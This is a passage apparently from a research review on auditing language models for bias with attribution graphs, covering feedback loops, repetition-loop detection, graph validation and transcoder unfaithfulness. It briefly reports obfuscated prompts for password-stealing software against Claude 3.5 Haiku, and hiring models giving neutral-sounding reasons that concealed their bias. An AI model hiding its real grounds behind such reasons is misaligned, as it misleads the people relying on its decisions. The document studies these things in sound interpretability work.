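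The weight from one sentence to the next is 0.9 every time, so a tester who examined a single step would see nothing unusual. Suppose the weight is 0.9 for mothers and 0.5 for everyone else. Both groups start with the same level of doubt, and by the second sentence the levels differ by only 0.04. By the end of a long assessment, the model has almost five times as much doubt about the mothers as about everyone else.

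### Copenhagen and Denmark

Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another through successive layers in the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which is the clearest published example of features doing this.

The chain resembles a loop unrolled into a line. One Copenhagen feature activates a Denmark feature, which then supports a different Copenhagen feature in a later layer, so the chain never returns to the same node and must end by the model's last layer. Grouping features can hide this. If a researcher put all the Copenhagen features into one supernode and all the Denmark features into another, the simplified graph would have arrows in both directions, although the computation never runs backwards.

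The cross-layer graph does not show this chain, and Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model works by mutual reinforcement. To find out, a researcher could suppress the early Denmark features in the original model and check whether the later Copenhagen features weaken.

If a per-layer transcoder has no feature for one step of a long chain, the path in the graph breaks there and the reader can't trace it any further back.

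Influence scores can also hide reinforcement. Suppose feature A, with an activity of 1, is the only source for feature B, with an activity of 2, and B is the only source for feature C, with an activity of 4. The signal doubles at each step, but the scoring method rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, so both edges become 1. An auditor looking for amplification therefore needs the original activities. If features for motherhood and unreliability strengthened each other over ten layers, a cross-layer graph ranked by influence might show a simple path from motherhood to refusal without the build-up.

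### When a model repeats itself

Each token a language model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so a loop can continue as long as the model keeps writing. The best-studied case is repetition, where a model writes the same passage over and over. The main recent studies of repetition used tools other than attribution graphs.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, came closest to measuring the strength of a loop. They gave eleven open models a passage repeated up to 200 times and recorded the probability of each token that would continue the repetition. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of another complete copy. For a ten-token passage, that chance is about 90% if each token has a probability of 0.99, and about 99% if each has a probability of 0.999. In the experiments, the probabilities rose steeply over the first few repetitions, and most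 then kept rising slowly.

The software that picks each token also affects whether the model can escape. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 90%. Once the repeated token reaches 90% by itself, it is the only option left. After 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, half of the test sentences had reached this point at every position. Without a cut-off, escape is always possible but may be very unlikely. When Chen and Wang removed the cut-off and kept the sampling temperature (the amount of randomness) fairly low, 53 of 360 structured texts from Qwen3-4B, such as tables and lists, still looped until they reached the length limit, compared with 59 under the default settings. An attribution graph stops at the model's scores for the next token, so it would not show the sampling software's part in the loop.

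*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how loops begin in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers tested models on competition mathematics problems, with the software always choosing the most likely token. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with only 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model that served as its teacher. The researchers concluded that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

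They showed one way this can happen by training small transformers to find a path through a simple network. At a junction with five branches, the training examples took the correct branch 70% of the time and went back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the branches apart spreads the 70% evenly over all five, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most likely move, so a model that always picks the most likely move goes back every time. Choosing moves more randomly made the models loop less, but it didn't correct their failure to learn.

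### Signs of a loop inside the model

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked inside reasoning models for signs of an approaching loop. They wrote 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, and Claude Opus 4.1 in reasoning mode looped on about 5%.

The researchers drew what they call a reasoning graph, which differs from an attribution graph. They sorted the model's internal states for each sentence into 200 clusters and drew an arrow from each sentence's cluster to the next one's. This graph can contain cycles because the model can return to a cluster, but its arrows show only the order of the sentences, not causation. In loops of repeated statements, the model started to circle among the same few clusters while its wording was still changing. *Rewriting or Reweighting?*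 (2026) reports a similar pattern in several examples, where the internal states began to move towards a region associated with repetition while the model was writing the passage for the first time.

Duan and colleagues used this to build an early warning system. A simple classifier scores each sentence's internal state, and the system raises an alarm if the running total of the scores stays high. Across eight models, it caught 64–76% of the loops, on average about 36 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised false alarms on 24–34% of normal outputs, which is a high rate if loops are rare. For example, if 50 of 1,000 outputs loop, a detector that catches 76% of loops and has a 28% false alarm rate would raise 38 correct alarms and 266 false ones.

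Attention seems to help keep a loop going. Duan and colleagues observed that repeated text attracted more and more of the model's attention, but they did not test the effect of changing that attention. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention called *LoopGuard*. When it detects a loop, it removes the repeated passages from the KV cache, where a language model stores earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every token. On prompts designed to cause loops, LoopGuard reduced the share of outputs that looped by more than 90 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also argue that some memory-saving software makes loops worse, because it keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones.

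A standard attribution graph would miss this mechanism because it treats attention as fixed. For a repeated sentence, the graph would probably show that the model copied its earlier words, but not why it attended to them, unless the researcher also traced the attention scores.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features involved in repetition. They collected texts in which a Qwen model had repeated itself endlessly, then compared each feature's activity at the first and last appearances of the same token. Some features rose sharply around the start of the loop and stayed high, but were near zero in ordinary text. Amplifying these features in normal outputs caused repetition, and suppressing them in repetitive outputs reduced it.

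These results cover both halves of a feedback loop, since repetition goes with higher feature activity and higher activity produces more repetition. The researchers didn't measure the loop's gain. The same features were also active during harmless repetition, such as when a user asks the model to repeat a question, so high activity alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

Loops that look the same can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) made the small model Pythia-1.4B produce identical repeated text in two settings. In the first, the repetition arose by itself after a human-written sentence. In the second, the prompt already contained two copies of the passage. One attention head strongly promoted repetition in the first setting and suppressed it in the second, while another promoted it only in the second. An auditor who traced one looping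 assessment therefore couldn't assume that the others worked the same way.

### Linking graphs across steps

An auditor could trace a loop through generated text by joining the graphs for successive tokens. The graph for a late token has an input node for every earlier token, including those the model wrote. The auditor would connect the input node of each model-written token to the output node for that token in the earlier graph. A path could then run from the application to a doubtful remark in the second sentence, and then to a refusal in the tenth. The combined graph has no cycles because each token adds new nodes, so a loop would appear as a repeating pattern, such as doubt, remark, doubt, remark.

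Researchers have built parts of this. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a separate transcoder graph for each step of a model's reasoning. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) links the steps together, but the nodes in its graphs are tokens or sentences, not features. Its method, CAGE, scores how much each earlier piece of text influenced each new one, then adds up the influence along every path back to the prompt.

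Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on multi-step tasks with four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. It improved measures of faithfulness by up to 40% on average over methods that count only the prompt's direct influence on each token. In one example, only CAGE showed that the model kept track of facts it had already used so that it didn't repeat them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes two other methods, FlashTrace and VTRACE, that also follow influence through generated tokens.

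CAGE can't measure a gain above 1, because it sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each new piece of text add up to 1. In the lender's example with a gain of 0.9, once doubt has levelled off, 90% of it comes from the previous sentence and 10% from the application. With a gain of 1.1, doubt would grow with every sentence, but the previous sentence's share would only approach 100%, so the graph would look much like one for a steady loop. Removing the negative influences also hides any tendency the model has to correct itself. Walker and Ewetz removed them because negative values make the totals unstable over many steps. They justify the rescaling by analogy with an earlier method that assumes a model conserves information from layer to layer.

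### Estimating the gain

An auditor needs the original effects, before any rescaling, to estimate a gain. Suppose one extra unit of doubt makes the model 30 percentage points more likely to write a doubtful remark, and such a remark adds 2 units of doubt to the next sentence. This route contributes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Suppose attention also carries 0.3 units directly from the old sentence to the new one. The gain is then 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Effects multiply along a route and add up across routes, so a strong loop can consist of steps that each look modest.

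Linked graphs could identify the routes, but they would give only a rough estimate of the gain. Their edges are accurate only near the original prompt, and writing a word is all or nothing, whereas the edges describe gradual changes. A more reliable way is to measure the gain in the real model:

1. Raise the doubt feature slightly in one sentence.
2. Let the model write many different continuations, and do the same without the change.
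3. Compare the average level of doubt in each later sentence.

If the gain is 0.9, an initial increase of 1 becomes 0.9 in the next sentence, 0.81 in the second and 0.73 in the third. The auditor could repeat this with pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a mother, and check whether the gain differs.

A simpler test needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor inserts a doubtful remark into some assessments, lets the model finish them, and compares the refusal rate with that for unaltered assessments. This would show whether early doubt leads to more refusals, and whether it does so more often for mothers. The graphs could then help the auditor find which features carry the effect and where an engineer might interrupt it.

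None of these studies examined a biased loop, and it is unclear whether anyone has linked attribution graphs to measure one. Repetition is also much easier to detect than growing doubt, because a program can recognise identical text, but an assessment might become steadily more negative without ever repeating a phrase.

### Loops through decisions and data

A model's decisions can also affect the data it learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses systems that predict where crime will occur, send police there, and then learn from the crimes those officers discover. It uses a mathematical model to prove that such a system can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

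As a simplified example, suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but past records list 60 incidents in one and 40 in the other. Each day the system sends a patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol records one more. After 100 days, the first district has 160 recorded incidents and the second still has 40. The first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%, even though the amounts of crime in the two districts stayed equal.

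An attribution graph of the prediction model might show that a high number of recorded incidents led to a high prediction, which looks reasonable. It couldn't show that the model's own earlier predictions had produced many of those records. If the first district actually had four times as much crime, the model could receive the same numbers, and the graph would be identical. The model's input doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish the two cases, so no method that examines only the model's computation can recover it.

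The lender has a similar problem, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its model wrongly refuses many mothers, the next model will have fewer examples of mothers who repaid their loans. The gain around this loop is the model's response to the records multiplied by the effect of its decisions on later records, and a graph can help only with the model's response.

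Comparing graphs from successive models might show that a path from motherhood to refusal had become stronger. The comparison would be difficult because retraining changes the model's weights, and a transcoder trained for the new model may have different features. Even a clear change wouldn't show whether past refusals had caused it. The lender could investigate that by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and recording how many repay.

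Ensign and colleagues likewise corrected the problem without altering the model's internal workings. They changed which discovered crimes the system learned from, and this allowed it to learn the true crime rates. Adding crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback but did not remove it.

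## How is a graph validated, and how can it mislead?

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how a model produced an output. It describes the local replacement model. Researchers add back whatever the transcoder missed, so this model's output matches the original's exactly, but the original may have reached that output in a different way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied in place of a human patient. Findings about the mouse apply to people only if the two bodies work in the same way.

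Researchers test graphs with interventions. They change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies.

### Testing a path

In the graph for the acronym "DAG", features for "Digital" and "Analytics" both feed a group for saying "DA", which then supports the full answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested such paths in four steps:

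1. Choose a supernode, such as "Digital", and work out from the graph which later supernodes should weaken without it.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record every feature's activity.
3. Reverse the sign of each feature in the supernode, so that an activity of 4 becomes −4, and run the model again.
4. Compare the later supernodes and the output probabilities with their original values.

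Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for saying its first letter. The "DA" group weakened when the researchers suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph implied.

An intervention can also show that two paths are separate. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path in the graph ran from the word "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing the features on either path made "basketball" much less likely but had a smaller effect on the features on the other path.

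The finer details of the results don't always match the graph. In the 36 + 59 example, reversing the "6" features gave 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same logic, reversing the "9" features should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

As with the "can't answer" features, researchers often have to change a feature's activity a lot to see an effect, so they reverse features instead of setting them to zero. Reversing the single feature for an "A" in the middle of the acronym barely affected "DAG" until they set it to minus five times its original activity. Such a strong change may put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, so the result is weaker evidence than one at normal strength.

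Researchers usually suppress groups of features because suppressing a single feature often makes no difference. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing one feature at a time from a cross-layer transcoder had no effect for most features. On average, only about 185 features had an effect in Gemma 2 2B, and about 255 in Llama 3.2 1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other features can make up for the missing one. An auditor who switched off one motherhood feature and saw no change in the lender's decision therefore couldn't conclude that motherhood played no part.

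### Constrained patching and fixed attention

Interventions are awkward with cross-layer transcoders because each feature writes to many layers. If a researcher changes a feature that writes to layers 2 and 3, the change at layer 2 may already alter the MLP's output at layer 3. Adding the feature's own change at layer 3 could then count the same effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs once, from the original run, and hold the MLPs at those values through a chosen range of layers, after which the model runs normally. If the range is layers 1 to 5, a change may reach a feature at layer 3, but the fixed values at layers 4 and 5 overwrite most or all of its further effects.

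The result therefore depends on where the range ends. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several end points and used the one with the largest effect, which tends to make a mechanism look stronger than it is. They also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range to include knock-on effects. This method is less suitable for testing a particular edge, because errors build up as the transcoder repeatedly processes its own output.

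The researchers also hold attention at its original pattern during these tests. The edges in a graph depend on that pattern, so letting attention change would add effects that the graph does not include. But if a motherhood feature changes which parts of an application the model attends to, the test will miss that effect. An auditor can rerun the intervention and let attention change, which gives a better estimate of the full effect on the decision.

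With attention fixed, a test of a single edge is almost certain to succeed, because the researchers calculated the edge from the model's weights and the intervention sends a signal through those same weights. Ameisen and colleagues concede that direct interactions are "nearly forced to be confirmed". Testing whether the effect continues further along the path is more informative. Suppose a graph shows motherhood features activating a feature for unreliability, which then leads to refusal. If the auditor suppresses the motherhood features, the unreliability feature will weaken almost automatically, so a change in the model's decision is much better evidence for the path.

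### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, measured the relative change in each later feature, and compared these changes with the graph's influence scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, averaged 0.72.

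The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. But the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and some pairs of features probably had direct edges that were almost certain to pass. An average over many pairs is also weak evidence about any particular edge, such as the one an accusation of bias depends on.

In a related test, researchers measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output probabilities. Influence scores predicted this change better than direct edges to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity alone.

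Another experiment compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. The researchers made the same small change inside both models and recorded how each one's internal state shifted at later layers. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Two arrows of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would also have an error of 0.4 (2 − 2 × 0.8) and would be about 37 degrees apart.

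The discrepancies grew over later layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, but its size could become extremely inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalisation denominators are responsible, because the original model rescales a large change and the substitute doesn't. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction. Their errors were smaller after one layer but built up slightly faster in the largest of them.

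Short paths are therefore more trustworthy than long ones. This is a problem for bias testing, because a path from the words "maternity leave" to a refusal could run through most of the model's layers.

### Prompts that error nodes swallow

Error nodes are the most visible weakness in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and random capital letters, and the model refused. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active where the answer began, but the researchers couldn't trace what had activated them.

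They think the transcoder failed because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Loan applications will rarely be that unusual, but some will be more unusual than others. Applications from people who write in a second language, use a regional dialect or have difficulty spelling might produce graphs with more error nodes. If so, an auditor would understand less about why these applicants were refused than about why others were, and these applicants may be the most at risk of bias. Comparing completeness and replacement scores between groups would show whether this had happened.

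Even a graph with few error nodes can mislead its reader if the feature labels are too coarse.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model perfectly while leaving out a step of its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a tiny model that the researchers built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked.

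The model takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. It checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both $e$ and $f$ are 0. The second layer has a single neuron, $i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which equals 1 only if both pairs differ. The model therefore computes the answer in two steps, and it cannot give the right answer without the second-layer neuron.

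The researchers trained both types of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. The per-layer transcoder found both steps. The cross-layer transcoder also reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. It had learned a kind of lookup table, with one first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that give the answer 1. Those features wrote the final answer directly, so the graph would show no intermediate step.

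Training favors this shortcut because extra outputs from an active feature add little to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the combined size of everything the feature writes. If one feature writes with a strength of 1 to each of four layers, the combined size is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, whereas four separate features, each writing with the same strength to one layer, would have a total size of 4. The tanh function in the penalty further lowers the single feature's penalty relative to that of the four.

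In an online discussion of the work, one reader argued that a single layer could compute the whole function, so it might not matter that the transcoder did it in one step. The researchers replied that the real model uses two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the problem. Another reader cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions for new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but thought that faithfulness required more. For example, one program might multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. Both would give correct answers, but a description of one would be wrong about the other.

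If someone erased the intermediate results $e$ to $h$ after the first layer, the original model could no longer produce a 1, but the transcoder's first-layer features would still write it. An engineer who relied on the transcoder would therefore mispredict the effect of removing the intermediate step.

In a biased model, the intermediate step may matter most. Suppose the lender's model infers from several harmless details that an applicant is a mother, and then penalises motherhood. A cross-layer graph might connect the details directly to the refusal and omit the inference, which is the internal proxy the auditor is looking for.

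How often this happens in real language models is less certain. The researchers found that their cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while a per-layer transcoder had similar numbers throughout. They also compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing a phrase from a common software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, but the cross-layer graph suggested that the model had memorised the text. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This supports the per-layer account, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism. The hidden chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features may be another example of this problem.

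### Features that the original model doesn't have

A transcoder can also learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), the original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list. Two neurons per number are enough, because $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$. With random training data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons.

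Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder memorised this example, developing an extra feature that recognised it and produced its answer, because this let it use one feature instead of three. The original model does nothing special with the example. If an auditor trained a transcoder on loan applications, standard wording in the applications might produce similar features. A graph could then suggest that the lender's model had memorised phrases that it processes like any others.

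Olah proposed a remedy based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a layer changes when each input changes slightly. Two mechanisms may produce the same output but respond differently to small changes in the input. In the toy model, penalising differences between their Jacobians removed the invented feature.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this kind of agreement in real models. They studied 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. These neuron features accounted for about half of the feature activity in later layers. For Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real MLP was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone also reached 0.3, while all the other features together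 reached about 0.05.

Features that didn't resemble neurons were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, then looked for features that appeared in both. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other, and about half of those were neuron features. An auditor could therefore find a motherhood feature in one transcoder and no equivalent in another trained on the same data.

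In one case study, removing the contributions of the neuron features involved in arithmetic cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. But transcoder features captured some clear concepts that no single neuron represented. For example, Gemma 3 4B had no neuron just for "red", while a few transcoder features combined two to four neurons each to isolate the colour.

The low Jacobian score doesn't prove that most graphs are wrong. Olah warns against expecting a perfect match, because superposition blurs a layer's Jacobian. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes to the input, not the larger interventions that researchers use to check a graph. Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is preliminary and comes from two small models, in which features that wrote more strongly to later layers tended to resemble neurons less. They suspect these connections across layers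 don't reflect what the original model does.

### Tests on known mechanisms

Researchers can judge a graph more directly if they already know how the model performs a task. One well-studied case is the "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier research identified MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used the task to study per-layer transcoders. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later used it to check whether a graph from a cross-layer transcoder would reveal the known mechanism.

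The match was only partial. The researchers made a graph for the 1711 prompt, selected the most influential features, and calculated which final years each one promoted for about 100 different starting years. Many favoured later years, but the top-ranked feature for the answer "18" strongly promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was 1711.

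Some influential features had no obvious purpose. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, and another promoted multiples of five. A feature that ranked 14th out of 137 favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. If the task had been to assess a loan application, an auditor might have based a speculative explanation of the decision on any of these features.

The experiment may understate how well the method works. Goodfire chose all the features from a single prompt, and averaging over many prompts might have removed the odd ones. The researchers also examined each feature's direct contribution to the output separately, without intervening in the model, so they could have missed features that work only in combination.

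A language model whose units are known in advance allows a stricter test. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and designed it to be easy to interpret. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at once, which forces each neuron to specialise. Given a short description of a neuron, another AI model could distinguish texts that activated it from texts that didn't with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

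The researchers then trained a transcoder on the middle layer and checked whether it recovered the neurons. The transcoder reproduced the layer's output with an error of 1%, but the closest match to a neuron's output vector had an average cosine similarity of just 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465.

The transcoder therefore imitated the layer almost perfectly but recovered its parts only roughly. The researchers had also made the task easier by giving it the correct number of features and the correct number that could be active at once. Nobody knows either number for a commercial model. The experiment tested the features of only one layer, so it doesn't show how errors in several layers would combine in a graph.

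To run a similar test for bias, researchers could train a model to penalise a combination such as motherhood and a career break. They could then ask auditors who don't know about the penalty to look for it with attribution graphs.

### Plausible explanations from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested so many areas of its brain that some appeared, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the insides of AI models has a similar problem.

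The paper gives an example using BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones, so the network had learned nothing about language. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and still found internal measurements that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple classifier trained on its internal states also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

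Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations, but the classifier is a harder problem because a random network scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it. A classifier can therefore still pick up traces of words such as "awful". Similarly, an untrained network might contain units that respond to "maternity leave" because the phrase changes the numbers it receives. Finding a motherhood feature is thus weak evidence that a model has learned to treat mothers differently.

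The same paper cites studies in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random language models and circuit-finding methods produced explanations of random networks. The exhaustive circuit studies used toy models, so they don't show how often a transcoder graph of a large model would mislead in this way.

Randomness inside the interpretability tool can also go unnoticed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which key parts kept their random starting values or could move only slightly from them. Shi and colleagues report that versions that stayed close to their starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. High scores for readable features therefore don't guarantee that the tool has found the units a model uses.

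Even a trained network may allow several explanations that fit equally well. Suppose either of two features is enough to cause a refusal. An auditor who suppressed them one at a time would see no change, because the other feature would still cause the refusal, and might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Activating each one separately would show that both can cause refusals, but the auditor could then explain the same decision in two different ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, with the uncertainty about each, instead of choosing one.

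### A protocol for a bias claim

Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender's model refuses mothers with career breaks because motherhood features strengthen a feature for unreliability. These steps would guard against most of the failures above:

1. State the path in advance. The auditor uses one set of applications to choose the features, the range of layers and the strength of the intervention, then writes down what result would refute the claim. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is a good example. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the planning study set two conditions that could each have failed: the model had to represent a word before writing it, and that representation had to affect what it wrote.

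2. Use matched prompts. The auditor compares four versions of each application (mother or father, with or without a career break) and a control with an irrelevant change. The path should be strongest for the mother with the break.

3. Intervene in the real model. The auditor suppresses the motherhood features and checks both the unreliability feature and the decision, first with attention fixed and then with it free to change. Activating the same features in the father's application should make a refusal more likely. If suppression has no effect, the auditor should look for a backup path before dropping the claim.

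4. Compare with random features. The auditor repeats the intervention with random groups that have the same size, layers and typical activity. If suppressing the motherhood features reverses 30 of 100 refusals and the random groups reverse 25 on average, most of the effect is general disruption. With 20 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and the real group reaches it only by beating all of them.

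5. Compare with an untrained model. The auditor gives a copy of the model random weights, trains a new transcoder on it, and repeats the search for a path. Reusing the old transcoder would make this test too easy, because it would fit the random model so badly that error nodes would fill the graph. If the search produces an equally convincing path, the original finding means little. A cheaper check is to shuffle the labels that say which applicants are mothers and then repeat the analysis.

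6. Retest on new prompts. These should include real applications as well as carefully written ones, and the auditor should not adjust the features or the strength of the intervention at this stage. Training a second transcoder from different starting values would show whether the path depends on one particular set of features.

7. Report failures. The report should give the number of applications traced, the number of graphs that were too incomplete to read, and how both figures differed between groups. It should also list the interventions that failed and any other paths that explained the decisions equally well.

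An auditor who only wants ideas about where to look can skip most of this validation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its demands because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. If a graph suggests that career breaks count more heavily against mothers, the auditor can write a few hundred matched applications and compare the decisions. That would establish whether the model treats mothers differently. The auditor would need the full protocol only to make a claim about how the model does so.

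## What have studies of bias inside models found?

Researchers have found signs of bias inside language models whose answers pass ordinary bias tests. Most of this evidence comes from studies of single directions in a model's internal state. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, and researchers measure how far the state points along it, much as they would measure the activity of one feature. A few studies have used graphs, but none used the transcoder graphs that Anthropic's researchers developed.

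### Internal signals behind similar answers

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, tested whether three open models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, represent some users as more competent than others. They wrote one set of sentences in which the user sounds like an expert and another in which the user sounds like a beginner. They averaged the model's internal states over each set, and the difference between the two averages gave them an expertise direction, $e$. The expertise score of a prompt is

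$$E = h \cdot \frac{e}{\|e\|},$$

where $h$ is the internal state at the prompt's last token. If $e$ is (3, 4), dividing it by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). A state of (5, 0) then scores 3, and a state of (5, 1) scores 3.8.

The researchers took 2,000 questions that people in 20 occupations might ask and added a line in which the user mentioned their gender, race, income, age or education. They recorded the expertise score and the reading level of the model's answers, expecting a model to use more complex language for someone it represents as an expert. In the two larger models, adding the expertise direction to the internal state raised the reading level.

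Race and gender shifted the expertise score but had little effect on the reading level, while income affected both. The shifts didn't follow one stereotype. Gemma 2 2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma 2 9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Mentioning a relevant occupation generally narrowed the differences in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, but often widened them in Gemma 2 9B.

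A shift in the score is weaker evidence of bias than a shift in the answers, because any change in wording moves the internal state, and some of that movement will probably fall along the expertise direction by chance. Fuentes and Mueller also ran a hiring task with 111 CVs for an IT job, using names that suggested the candidate's race and gender. Neither the hiring rates nor the expertise scores differed significantly by race or gender. Adding or subtracting the expertise direction did change the model's decisions. In Gemma 2 2B, the hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when the researchers added the direction and fell to 24.8% when they subtracted it. This internal estimate can therefore affect the models' decisions, but the researchers found no evidence in the hiring task that a candidate's name shifts it enough to do so.

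*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports a similar experiment on approval decisions. The researchers chose 32 applicants whom the model had approved and whose names are associated with White people. At several late layers, they measured the average difference in internal states between demographic groups, then added each difference to the applicants' internal states at layer 24. Adding the difference from layer 46 at a strength of 10 turned every approval into a denial. The differences from layers 44 and 46 reversed more decisions than the one from layer 24. The researchers conclude that the model amplifies the demographic signal from layer to layer.

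This experiment couldn't show which features are responsible for the amplification, but an attribution graph might. However, growth in the residual stream might explain part of the result. The stream often grows from layer to layer, so a difference measured in a later layer may simply be larger, and a larger intervention reverses more decisions.

### Bias that appears in realistic prompts

Earlier studies changed the names on CVs, told the model not to discriminate, and found little bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the instruction not to discriminate but made the prompts more realistic. They added a company name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

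With these details, gaps in interview rates reached 12%. Bias appeared in commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and in open ones (Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 24B). It always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

This is an interaction, because the effect of the name depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks also found that particular combinations of details could increase or change the bias unpredictably. They discovered all this with an outcome test, without an attribution graph. Earlier tests had missed it because their prompts were too simple.

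The models could also infer race from other information. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. Some CVs named Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others named Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. This detail was enough to produce bias. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed the bias.

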